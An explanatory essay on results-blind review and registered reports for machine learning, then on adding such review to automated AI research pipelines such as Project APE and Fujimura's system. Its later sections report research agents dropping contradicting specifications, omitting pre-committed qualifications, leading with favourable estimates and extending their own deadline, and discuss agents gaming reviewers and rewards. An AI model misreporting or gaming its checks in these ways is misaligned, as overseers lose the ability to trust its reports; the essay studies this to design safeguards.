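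## Whether results-blind review fits performance-driven machine learning

Many machine learning papers claim that a new method scores higher than an existing one. If the method fails, the team has mostly learned that one more idea doesn't work, whereas a psychologist who finds that a song doesn't make people feel older or younger has still learned something about songs. The value of such a machine learning paper depends mostly on whether the method works, so a reviewer who can't see the score lacks the main evidence that the paper is worth publishing.

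If one new idea in ten works and reviewers can't tell in advance which one, a conference that accepted proposals on their design alone would publish nine failures for every success. Authors can improve these odds by including pilot results, which registered reports allow. Suppose a small pilot succeeds for 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones would pass, so only about 31% of those that pass would work. Readers who want a method they can use would still find that most of the accepted papers report failures.

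Supporters of blind acceptance reply that the score is weaker evidence than it looks. Five researchers at a seminar on search and recommendation software complain in *Results-blind Reviewing* (Beel, Breuer and colleagues, 2023) that reviewers reject insightful papers for lack of improvement and pay little attention to methods when the results are impressive. In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, a column in AI Magazine, Gundersen (2021) cites several follow-up studies that support these doubts about scores. In one, researchers found that several refinements of a well-known image-generating technique were not the improvements their authors had claimed.

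Supporters and critics of results-blind review are probably thinking of different papers. If a method doubles the best previous performance and its code is public, other people can soon check the result, so hiding the score from reviewers would make no sense. But a lead of one or two points could easily come from luck or more careful tuning, and the design is then a better guide than the score.

### Practical obstacles

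Machine learning researchers seldom carry out a fixed design. They train a model, look at its errors, change something and train it again, and a plan that fixed every setting would rule out most of this. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest registering the range of settings to search, or the procedure for choosing among them. Researchers can then adjust the model as often as they like on the training and validation data, until they open the test data.

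Conference timetables are harder to get around. Most leading AI conferences meet once a year and review each paper in a single cycle. The *Call for Contributions* (2026) for ACM RecSys, a conference on recommender systems (software that suggests products, films or articles), set a deadline of 21 April for main-track papers, with decisions on 9 July and final versions due on 27 July. The 18 days between acceptance and the final version are too few to run a large study. Gundersen adds that authors may miss even a later deadline, which would leave the conference with a published plan and no results. He concludes that registered reports probably belong in journals.

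A conference and a journal can also share the reviewing. In 2020 the software engineering conference Mining Software Repositories introduced registered reports. Its reviewers assess the study plan, and the researchers later submit the finished paper to the journal Empirical Software Engineering. Researchers don't have to rush the study, and they still get to present the plan while they can change it.

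The best existing method may also change while reviewers are reading the plan. How much this matters depends on the claim. If the authors claim to have the best method available, a newer one can outperform it, but that can happen with a standard report as well. If they claim that a particular change to training raises accuracy by at least a point, they can still test this against last year's baseline. The plan can also include a rule for adding a newer baseline, such as the highest-scoring method with public code on the day training starts. For claims about language models in general, researchers can register a plan to test the next model that meets their criteria.

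Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, disagree about whether preregistration protects them from being scooped (beaten to publication). Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue in *Preregistering NLP research* that it does, because a private, dated plan shows who had the idea first and a team with in-principle acceptance can take its time. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) reply in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, written largely as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, that researchers may simply claim ideas earlier. In their example, Bob hurriedly registers a study and never runs it, while Ann, who would have run it, gives up.

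A journal could let Ann register the same study as Bob, but Søgaard and colleagues doubt that reviewers would treat the two studies equally. Reviewers in the field are already told to disregard rival work from the previous three months, and they seem to ignore this instruction. It would be better to keep each accepted plan confidential until the results are ready or a fixed period, perhaps a year, has passed. Bob's plan then couldn't discourage Ann. Søgaard and colleagues point out that both teams might do the same study, but two independent answers are often useful.

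They also raise an objection specific to null results. A researcher can show that a technique helps with a task by finding one version that works, but showing that it does not help would require trying every version on every dataset. They suggest that this difficulty, rather than prejudice among reviewers, may explain why NLP has so few negative papers. The asymmetry exists for general claims, but a positive result from one version on one dataset is just as narrow as a null one. Authors can avoid the problem by asking about a version and a setting that people actually use, and by stating in the plan how small an effect would count as no effect.

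### The NeurIPS workshops

The most direct trial took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. After a small trial in computer vision, researchers held workshops there in December 2020 and a year later. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers accepted benchmarks but objected to relying so heavily on performance as a proxy for progress. They called the format "pre-registration", although it was a registered report. Reviewers judged the reasons for expecting the idea to work and the quality of the experiment.

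The organisers' site for the second workshop, *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (2021), describes the procedure. Authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September 2021. Reviewers had about a week, authors had another week to respond, and decisions came on 22 October, 33 days after the deadline. Ten proposals were accepted and presented at the workshop on 13 December. Their authors then had until 7 May 2022, more than six months after acceptance, to submit finished papers to Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which publishes conference and workshop volumes.

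At the second stage, reviewers were to check that the authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments. This standard is looser than the usual Stage 2 rule against unapproved departures from the plan. It suits work in which code fails and settings need adjusting, but it leaves room for p-hacking.

The first workshop led to 23 finished papers, which appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021). Judging by their abstracts, 7 had negative or null results, 6 had positive results and 2 had mixed results. The other 8 abstracts do not give a clear outcome, and several still read like proposals.

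Six of the 15 papers with a stated outcome reported clear successes. That share, 40%, is close to the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found for first hypotheses in psychology, but with so few papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%. If all eight unclear papers had positive results, the share would rise to 61%, and if none did, it would fall to 26%. Some of the classifications are debatable, since the results in one abstract are described only as "promising". The volume contains no matched standard reports and does not show how many accepted proposals were never finished. But it shows that authors in this field will write up failures if a venue has already accepted the idea.

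Some of those failures are more useful than others. One team tested whether choosing the first examples to label carefully, rather than at random, improves active learning, in which a model selects the data that people label for it. They could not show that careful selection helped in the long run, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to try it. Another team combined a neural network with a simulated quantum circuit to play two Atari games and got no meaningful results. They suspected that their system was too small, so a reader can't tell whether the idea itself is flawed or would work in a larger system.

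The workshop also published successes. SFTrack++, a paper on a method for following objects through video, reported that its results supported the registered hypothesis. The method led by more than 1.1% in accuracy on two newer benchmarks and was competitive on three older ones. Readers can give that lead more credit than usual, provided the author had not run the experiments before submitting the proposal.

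In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues describe the 2020 trial as a success and mention several requests to repeat it. They gave three of the 2020 teams speaking slots in 2021 and held a panel on authors' experiences. The requests show that some researchers liked the format, but not that it improved their work. The workshop has apparently not become a regular event, since the computing publications index dblp lists proceedings for 2020 and 2021 but none later on its page *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

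### A two-part plan for predictive models

Researchers can also commit to a plan without waiting for reviewers. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) present a short two-part template that fits the usual sequence of training, validation and testing. Researchers complete the first part before training. It covers the question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the construction of the training and test sets, any filtering of the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After validation but before testing, they complete the second part, which describes the final model and how they trained it, states whether they have accessed the test data, and lists any changes to the first part.

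The template leaves the choice of model open until the second part, because trying several models on validation data does not bias a test score that nobody has seen. Researchers define the problem in the first part because its definition can greatly change the result. In earlier work, some of the template's creators predicted how often people would share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would reach 10 shares was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first without misusing the test data.

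Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, they received a version of the data with the outcome columns shuffled. Several needed reminders to commit to a measure or a way of transforming the data. One registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean, later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan.

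Five of the six students saw value in the procedure. But when the researchers asked what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three described steps such as changing the settings and testing again, even though they had just spent over an hour using a template meant to prevent this. The study is too small to show how common the habit is, and the students were working on an unfamiliar problem under time pressure. But it suggests that researchers need to understand why the test set is off limits, and that a form alone won't teach them. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the project, Jessica Hullman concedes that the template remains "an honor system".

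### What journals and conferences offer

For his column, Gundersen checked the websites of the 20 highest-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share both code and data, and none offered registered reports. He also searched Royal Society Open Science, which does offer them, but found none about AI.

Despite its title, the column defends the format. Gundersen considers several reasons why AI might not need it and rejects them all. He answers the suggestion that most AI research is theoretical by citing an earlier survey of leading conferences, in which 81% of the papers were experimental. He also rejects the idea that a crowded field corrects itself, because competition rewards whoever publishes the most impressive result first. He accepts that registered reports make no sense for theory or for research that is still looking for a hypothesis, and that researchers with a novel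 idea may need speed more than rigour, an exception that covers many of the papers the field values most.

At least one specialist journal, ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems, has since included registered reports among the types of paper it accepts in its call for submissions (ACM TORS, 2022). More recently, *ACM TORS Raises the Bar* announced stricter standards for papers that compare a new model with baselines on recorded data. These standards could improve more papers than an optional format that few authors choose, but reviewers still see the results. Reviewers also see the results at Transactions on Machine Learning Research, which opened in 2022 with acceptance criteria that do not require a method to beat the best existing score.

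Beel and colleagues want conferences to go further and try results-blind review. Authors would submit two versions of a finished paper, one with the results and one without. The same reviewers would judge the blinded version first, then decide again on the full version of each paper they had provisionally accepted. The track would need an earlier deadline than the others, and authors would get extra space to describe their methods.

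The second decision is the weak point, because reviewers can reject a paper for disappointing results once they see them, unless the conference restricts the reasons for rejection at that stage. Beel and colleagues recognise this and recommend that organisers pay special attention to the criteria for reversing an acceptance. In the seminar report by Bauer and colleagues, Norbert Fuhr, one of the seminar's organisers, proposed a simpler process in which the journal or conference would accept the paper, add the results and publish it.

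A voluntary track might attract mainly failed experiments, because authors with strong results would have little reason to hide them. Beel and colleagues therefore want to place the track in an established conference and make it prestigious. That may improve its reputation, but the track would still admit methods whose scores came from a long search before submission. A registered report tested on new data protects against this much better, and in machine learning it often adds only a few weeks of waiting.

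### Which studies fit

A study is a good fit for results-blind review if readers would want to know the answer whichever way it came out. The table applies this test to common types of machine learning research.

| Type of study | Use of a null result | What the plan must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of existing methods | People can choose the cheaper or simpler one | Equal tuning, and who picks the datasets |
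| Ablation (removing one part of a method) | Users can drop that part | Whether to retune the rest after removing it |
| Replication | Users know to be wary of the original claim | How large a difference counts as a failure |
| Scaling prediction | Developers stop relying on the trend | The predicted range, before anyone trains the larger model |
| Safety evaluation | An upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in the test | Prompts, scoring rules and number of trials |
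| Search for a better method | Usually little, because another version might work | Not much, since the design keeps changing |

Comparisons fit results-blind review well because their authors need not favour any method. One of the NeurIPS papers set out to compare four existing ways of training a model across many devices without pooling their data, and any ranking would have been useful. Ablations fit for a similar reason. Bell and Kampman note that reported gains often come from changes in settings instead of the feature authors credit, and an ablation with a fixed tuning procedure can separate the two.

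In a scaling prediction, researchers use small models to forecast the performance of a larger one. They usually can't afford to train the large model twice, so a plan registered before training is more credible than one for an experiment that takes ten minutes. Early review is also most useful here, because a design fault could waste a lot of computing. Søgaard and colleagues, who are sceptical of preregistration for most NLP research, suggest preregistration should perhaps be compulsory for training very large language models.

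Safety evaluations suit results-blind review partly because developers have an interest in the outcome. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate of that behaviour in the test is about 1%. The plan should include a positive control, such as a model deliberately trained to misbehave. A public plan could let a developer train a model to pass, so the evaluators may need to seal the prompts until testing is over.

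Søgaard and colleagues would sort studies differently, by the harm a false positive could do. They would require a reviewed plan only for confirmatory studies where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those on medical or legal software. They argue that open code and fast replication correct errors elsewhere with little effort. The failed reproductions that Gundersen cites suggest that correction can take years, during which other researchers build on the error. Still, harm is a sensible guide to where reviewers should spend their limited time, and they should start with high-risk studies whose null results would be useful.

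Results-blind review suits an open-ended search for better performance badly, even if the stakes are high. Researchers can't say in advance which version of a method they will end up with, and readers gain little from a list of the versions that failed. Researchers should publish the search as exploratory work, report the number of attempts, and use a registered report to test the resulting claim.

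### Recasting a "new method beats baseline" paper

Suppose the inventors of training method B find that it classifies images 2.1 points more accurately than method A, after trying 50 settings for B and 5 for A. Hullman names this kind of imbalance as one way a new method can look better than it is. It often happens without any intent to mislead, because people work harder on their own ideas.

The imbalance alone could account for much of the lead. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the accuracy of each across randomly chosen settings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 5 settings is 1.16 points above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 points above. B would lead by about 1.1 points only because the team tuned it more.

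A standard report would have a title such as "B improves image classification". The team could instead ask whether B's accuracy exceeds A's by more than 1 point when both get the same tuning budget. The Stage 1 manuscript would present the 2.1-point lead as a pilot result, to give reviewers some evidence that B is worth testing. The study could run as follows.

1. The authors propose a range of settings for each method, and the editor invites someone who has worked on A to check that its range is fair.
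2. Software tries 20 random settings for each method and picks the one with the best validation accuracy.
3. It trains a final model for each method with the chosen settings and a new seed.
4. It also trains A with the settings from the pilot, and A with its chosen settings on only half of the training images.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 20 complete repetitions.
6. An independent group scores the final models on new images that the authors have never seen.

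Repeating the search matters because one search may find unusually good settings for B by luck, and training with more seeds would not correct for that. Each repetition takes 44 training runs, and the full study takes 880. At 8 hours a run, that is 7,040 GPU-hours. A reviewer might suggest a smaller network that trains in half an hour, which would cut the total to 440 GPU-hours, and the authors would then limit their claim to networks of that size.

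The run on half of the images is the quality check: A has to lose at least 2 points there on average.

If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.9 points across repetitions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 points either side of the observed difference. The study would have about a 93% chance of supporting the claim if B's true lead were 2 points, and the same chance of contradicting it if B had no lead.

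Suppose B's lead is 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.9. The whole interval is below 1 point, so the result contradicts the hypothesis. Someone using a small network with a similar tuning budget learns that switching to B would probably gain less than a point. If B still beats A at A's pilot settings by about 2 points, readers also learn that the original lead came mostly from poor tuning of A, and they may want to recheck other papers that used A with those settings.

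The result would not show that B is useless for larger networks or other kinds of image.

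## Building results-blind acceptance into an automated research pipeline

The new test of methods A and B needs an editor, an expert on A and an independent group to score the models, and few teams can arrange all that for one comparison. The operator of an automated research pipeline can give most of these jobs to separate agents and programs and apply the same rules to every study. The operator then has to decide what each agent may see, who can overrule it, and when it earns its reward.

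### The procedure

1. One agent writes a proposal in the form of an executable plan, with a verdict for each possible result. It attaches any pilot results and reports how many versions it tried. It has no access to the data for the final test.
2. A reviewer that runs on another company's model judges the question and the design. It can ask for changes or reject the plan. If the study is expensive or could do harm, a person decides.
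3. The operator enters the accepted plan in a numbered register, seals it and credits the proposing agent with its reward, holding back a part until the study is complete.
4. A separate program runs the frozen code on the final data, allows only the reruns that the plan permits, and logs each one.
5. A script applies the plan's verdict rule. A second reviewer compares the paper with the plan and the logs, and can reject it only for the kinds of failing that count at Stage 2 of a registered report.
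6. By a fixed deadline, the operator releases the result of every accepted plan, including null results, crashes and abandoned studies.

An agent's reward might be a score in further training, a place in a ranking or, less obviously, the operator's decision to keep its paper and discard others. Fujimura (2026) points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that the team behind the AI Scientist-v2 pipeline picked its most promising output to submit. An operator who does this creates publication bias even if no agent p-hacks.

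Rewarding agents for acceptance, which is decided before the results are known, removes a motive for p-hacking, but agents can favour positive results even without that motive. They learned to write papers from a literature made up mostly of positive results, and in earlier experiments a one-paragraph statement of belief was enough to bias their findings. So the pipeline also has to lock the analysis. An operator who controls every step could still cheat, so they would need an external register and attested runs to convince outsiders.

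### What the new reward buys

Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. In one pipeline, the operator rewards positive results, and each agent makes ten independent attempts and reports any success. In the other, the operator rewards agents when their designs are accepted, and each agent runs only the one test it committed to.

| | Reward for positive results, ten attempts | Reward at acceptance, one test |
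|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses with a positive result | 200 | 160 |
| False hypotheses with a positive result | 321 | 40 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 62% | 20% |
| Hypotheses with no positive result | 479, mostly unreported | 800, all released |

The 321 comes from the formula for repeated attempts, since 1 − 0.95^10 is about 40.1%, and 40.1% of 800 is about 321. In the first pipeline, an agent that makes ten attempts collects 521 rewards instead of 200, and the extra attempts take very little effort. In the second pipeline, it collects the same reward whatever it finds.

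If the agents reworked a single dataset, their attempts would be correlated and would produce fewer false positives. The single committed test misses 40 real effects, but it uses only one dataset, while ten independent attempts require ten. An agent that pooled all ten datasets for one committed test at a significance level of 0.1% would find practically all 200 true effects and, on average, about one false one.

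Even in the second pipeline, one positive result in five is false. Where computing is cheap, the operator can lower the significance level to 0.5% and keep power at 80% by using samples about 70% larger. The 800 false hypotheses would then produce 4 false positives, or about 2% of all positive results.

### Project APE and the check for p-hacking

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) produces economics papers on the effects of government policies. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Anthropic's Claude Code proposes questions, fetches public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Eleven models from seven providers rank ideas and review the work, and no model judges its own output. Software scans the code for invented data and tests whether the analysis replicates. A Google model then judges the finished papers against published economics articles in a tournament,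 where a paper that fails an integrity check receives extra losses.

Its agents also commit a research plan before the analysis, and SourcePulse's *ape-papers* explains that Git timestamps record the order. The public archive copies papers from a private repository as they are published, so outsiders can't confirm that a plan came first. The six listed review stages cover advice, theory, tables and figures, prose, referee reports and revision, but none compares the paper with its plan. The tournament judge also sees the results, so a paper's ranking can depend on them.

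The economist Scott Cunningham looked for p-hacking in 651 of the project's papers. He sent them to an OpenAI model, mainly to learn how AI agents think economists present their findings, according to his description in Digital Humanities Now. On 27 March 2026 he reported that the papers showed signs of p-hacking. He retracted the claim three days later, according to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' index of his posts.

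Cunningham's mistake came from rounding. Economists divide an estimate by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and usually call a result significant if this exceeds about 2, so a cluster of results just above 2 suggests p-hacking. Cunningham calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers in the papers. An estimate of 0.016 with a standard error of 0.012 has a t-statistic of 1.3, but rounding the two numbers to 0.02 and 0.01 makes it exactly 2. When he dropped the exact 2s, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where a value near 1 means almost no bunching.

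So the corrected check found no evidence that the papers were p-hacked. This is only weak evidence that they were not, because bunching reveals results pushed just past the threshold, and an agent that tried 18 outcomes and reported the strongest would often land well beyond it. In a separate experiment, Cunningham gave 300 Claude agents minimum-wage data and found that those nudged towards a particular answer quietly dropped specifications that contradicted it. He could see this because, as he explains in *Claude Code 50*, Claude Code saves a file of everything it did on a project, including abandoned work. A pipeline can pass that file to the reviewer who compares the paper with its plan.

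### An agent that chooses its own question

Fujimura's system, from October 2026, gives the agent more freedom. A person describes the research area in a sentence or two. An OpenAI agent then writes at least a dozen questions, scores them and picks one. A second OpenAI model criticises the top five without seeing the scores. The agent commits its plans before running the experiments that use them. An Anthropic model later reruns the study from its records, checks whether the plans came before the results, and reviews the draft.

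Fujimura reported five consecutive runs, two of which had negative or null main results. The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every first draft, and its main complaints were about interpretation. In one run, the agent tested whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match wetlands with similar water patterns. It planned control tests with scrambled data and, before seeing the results, wrote a rule that it would qualify its claim if the controls did as well as the real data. They did, but the agent reported the improvement in the abstract without the qualification. In another run, it opened the abstract with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The agent corrected both papers after review, but nobody reviewed the final versions.

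These cases are a good argument for step 5. The agents followed their plans while running the experiments but departed from them when writing up, and a reviewer who had access to the plan noticed.

Other safeguards depended on voluntary compliance. The agent decided whether its own question passed the system's checks, and in one run it kept a question that, by its own account, did not really need the recent technology the rules required. The critic could not reject anything, and it did not change the agent's choice of question in any run. Fujimura had also promised to report five runs after a pilot. After seeing three results, he counted the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last run. He disclosed this as a deviation, but with an outside register he would not have been the one to decide.

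### A protocol that records beliefs

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which tracks an agent's hypotheses instead of its papers. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of being true and can change it only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. Software permits the verdict "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or above and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. The agent can also shelve a hypothesis as "dormant" if it gives a reason. Nobody can delete entries from the protocol's log, so failed hypotheses stay visible.

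In tests on materials science, an agent without the protocol spent 83% of its recorded steps running tests and never explicitly updated a belief. With the protocol, agents settled every hypothesis, and evidence sometimes overturned their first guesses. But every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 was supported in the end. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them severely.

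The starting probability determines how much evidence a verdict requires. Moving a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.8 takes evidence that multiplies its odds by about 7, while moving it from 0.7 to 0.8 takes evidence that multiplies them by only about 1.7. An agent that sets its own starting probabilities therefore also sets how much evidence it needs. A separate model could assign those probabilities instead, or the plan could state beforehand how far each possible result would move them.

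| System | What software or a separate reviewer controls | What the agent or operator still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Project APE | Scans for invented data, replication tests, review by outside models | Whether the paper follows its plan, and the record of dates |
| Fujimura's system | A rerun of the study, and a check that plans came before results | The choice of question, the response to criticism, and which runs count |
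| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | The thresholds for a verdict, and a permanent log | Starting probabilities, and how severe the tests are |

None of the three accepts or rejects a study before its results exist, so an operator would have to add steps 2 and 3 to any of them. Outsiders also often lack the material for step 5. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

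### Proposals written to please the reviewer

When agents are rewarded for acceptance, they have a reason to write whatever the reviewer accepts. Fujimura's development runs suggest they might do so readily. When the instructions encouraged "problems of the AI era" and made them a basis for scoring, more than half of the questions from two models concerned AI or tools for it. After Fujimura replaced the field of computer science with a hint about societal problems, 14 of 15 questions concerned society. These shifts are large, but other instructions also changed between runs, so the comparisons are not controlled.

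An operator can make one reviewer's taste harder to exploit by drawing reviewers at random from several model families, since models differ in how they judge the same paper. In an external review of Fujimura's five papers, a Google model gave one paper 6 out of 10 and asked for minor revisions, while another company's model gave it 4 and recommended rejection in one of two reviews. The operator can also test the reviewers by submitting proposals with known fatal flaws and counting how many they accept.

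The model fees would be small, since each critique in Fujimura's system cost about $2, but people's time costs more. Models from different companies may all be swayed by the same persuasive phrases, so someone should reread a sample of the accepted plans. Checking 5% of 1,000 plans would take 50 hours at an hour each. Drawing reviewers at random also makes decisions less consistent, and some good plans will be rejected because of the reviewer they were assigned.

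### Safe and trivial questions

An agent that earns the same reward for every accepted plan does best by proposing questions that are quick to write and hard to fault, many of which will have obvious answers. Fujimura's agents earned no reward for acceptance, but they still converged on well-documented data. Four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite product, and in 19 of 20 external reviews the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the design. A tournament could add to this pressure. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) uses Project APE to study whether agents write better papers when they follow well-established lines of research. If they do, rewarding the winners would encourage agents to keep following those lines.

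The operator could ask several models to forecast each result before the study and give a larger reward when the result is uncertain. If p is the average forecast probability of a positive result, a reward proportional to p × (1 − p) would be about five times as large at 50% as at 95%. The forecasting models should have no stake in the plan.

This rule would undervalue a replication of something everyone wrongly believes. It would also reward questions settled by chance, such as which of two random seeds gives the higher accuracy. To exclude those, the reviewer can use one of the checks in Fujimura's instructions and ask what decision would change, and in which direction, for each possible answer. But judging importance can bring back the preference for positive results, as it did at Comparative Political Studies. An operator could reserve a fixed share of places for replications and pay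 for them at a flat rate.

### A flood of plans

AI has already made finished papers easy to produce. Cunningham, in *Claude Code 27*, counts about 3,800 publication slots a year in 87 economics journals and argues that a fivefold rise in submissions would overwhelm editors and referees. Each author gains by submitting more, but nearly everyone is worse off when they all do it. Reviewing study plans would probably make the problem worse, because an agent can write a plan without doing the study.

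A pipeline can limit the number of submissions by giving each agent a fixed budget, charging it for every submission, and setting aside the computing time for the study before review begins. However, agents will then hold back some unusual ideas that a reviewer might have liked. If outside teams can submit too, the charge also favours those with more money.

Registering many near-identical plans also causes a statistical problem. If agents register 20 versions of one false hypothesis and test each on separate data, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive, even though every study follows its plan. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a post on the blog dyb, presents a working paper on this kind of search by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres. Fishman and Sekeres recommend committing the whole set of possible tests and auditing the full record instead of the result that survives.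 In a pipeline, the operator would register the 20 versions as one entry, with a single verdict and a correction for 20 tests. Someone then has to decide which plans test the same hypothesis, and agents may disguise duplicates by rewording them.

### Careless execution

An agent whose reward is already secure has little reason to do the study well. Careless work often adds noise, which lowers power. If power in the second pipeline fell from 80% to 40%, the agents would find only 80 of the 200 true effects. A third of their positive results would be false, and about 14% of their null results would be false negatives, up from 5%.

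Locking the code doesn't help if it was carelessly written, so the reviewer should run it on simulated data with a known effect before acceptance. During the study, the plan's outcome-neutral quality checks can reveal a broken measurement. The operator can also plant occasional studies with known answers among the real ones and withhold the rest of the reward from agents that get them wrong. If one study in 20 is planted, the computing bill rises by about 5%.

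Holding back part of the reward is risky because it gives the agent a reason to make the quality checks pass. A separate program should run the checks, and the final reward must never depend on whether the hypothesis was supported. An agent that promptly reports a broken instrument should probably still receive most of its reward, or it will learn not to report such problems.

### Keeping a place for exploration

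Agents still need to search for ideas, and the pipeline can let them search freely if it denies them access to the data for the final tests. Suppose agents make ten attempts at each of the 1,000 hypotheses, as in the first pipeline, but treat the 521 positive results as exploratory and then run one committed test of each on new data. About 160 true hypotheses and 16 false ones succeed, so only 9% of the confirmed results are false. The unrestricted search does little harm because its results are used only to choose what to test.

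This requires 521 further tests and enough new data to run them. If there are no new data, the finding has to remain exploratory. Agents should get a fixed budget for exploration and no reward for exploratory results as such, or the old incentive will return.

Exploration can also continue inside an accepted study. Fujimura's agents labelled 54 of the 83 claims in their five papers as exploratory. Readers can use such claims if the label is as prominent as the claim, including in the abstract.

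### Would a decision record be enough?

The full procedure is a lot of work for a small project. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (PLOS Biology, December 2026), Trattner proposed a much lighter alternative, a short record kept during the work. Journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it influenced, and the record would let other people check those choices. It requires no reviewer before the study and no waiting, and it suits research whose direction changes every day.

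A complete record could also undo much of the damage from repeated attempts. If readers of the first pipeline's papers knew that an agent had made ten attempts, they could lower the significance level for each from 5% to 0.5%. About 39 false hypotheses would then pass, along with nearly all 200 true ones, so 16% of the positive results would be false. That rate is slightly lower than with the single committed test, but the ten attempts use ten times as much data.

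Results-blind acceptance in an automated pipeline depends on a complete record. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, objects that honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones can leave the box unticked. A record that researchers keep themselves has the same problem. Software can write a more reliable log, but the agent should not keep it. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds, so Fujimura relied on separate records for the times.

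A decision record also does not change which results are rewarded. An operator who keeps only papers with positive results will still publish mostly positive results. Each paper will accurately describe how the agent reached its result, but readers will not see the records of the discarded studies. For exploratory work, a decision record is probably all most teams need. If other people will act on the result, the operator should commit the test beforehand and give the record to whoever checks it.
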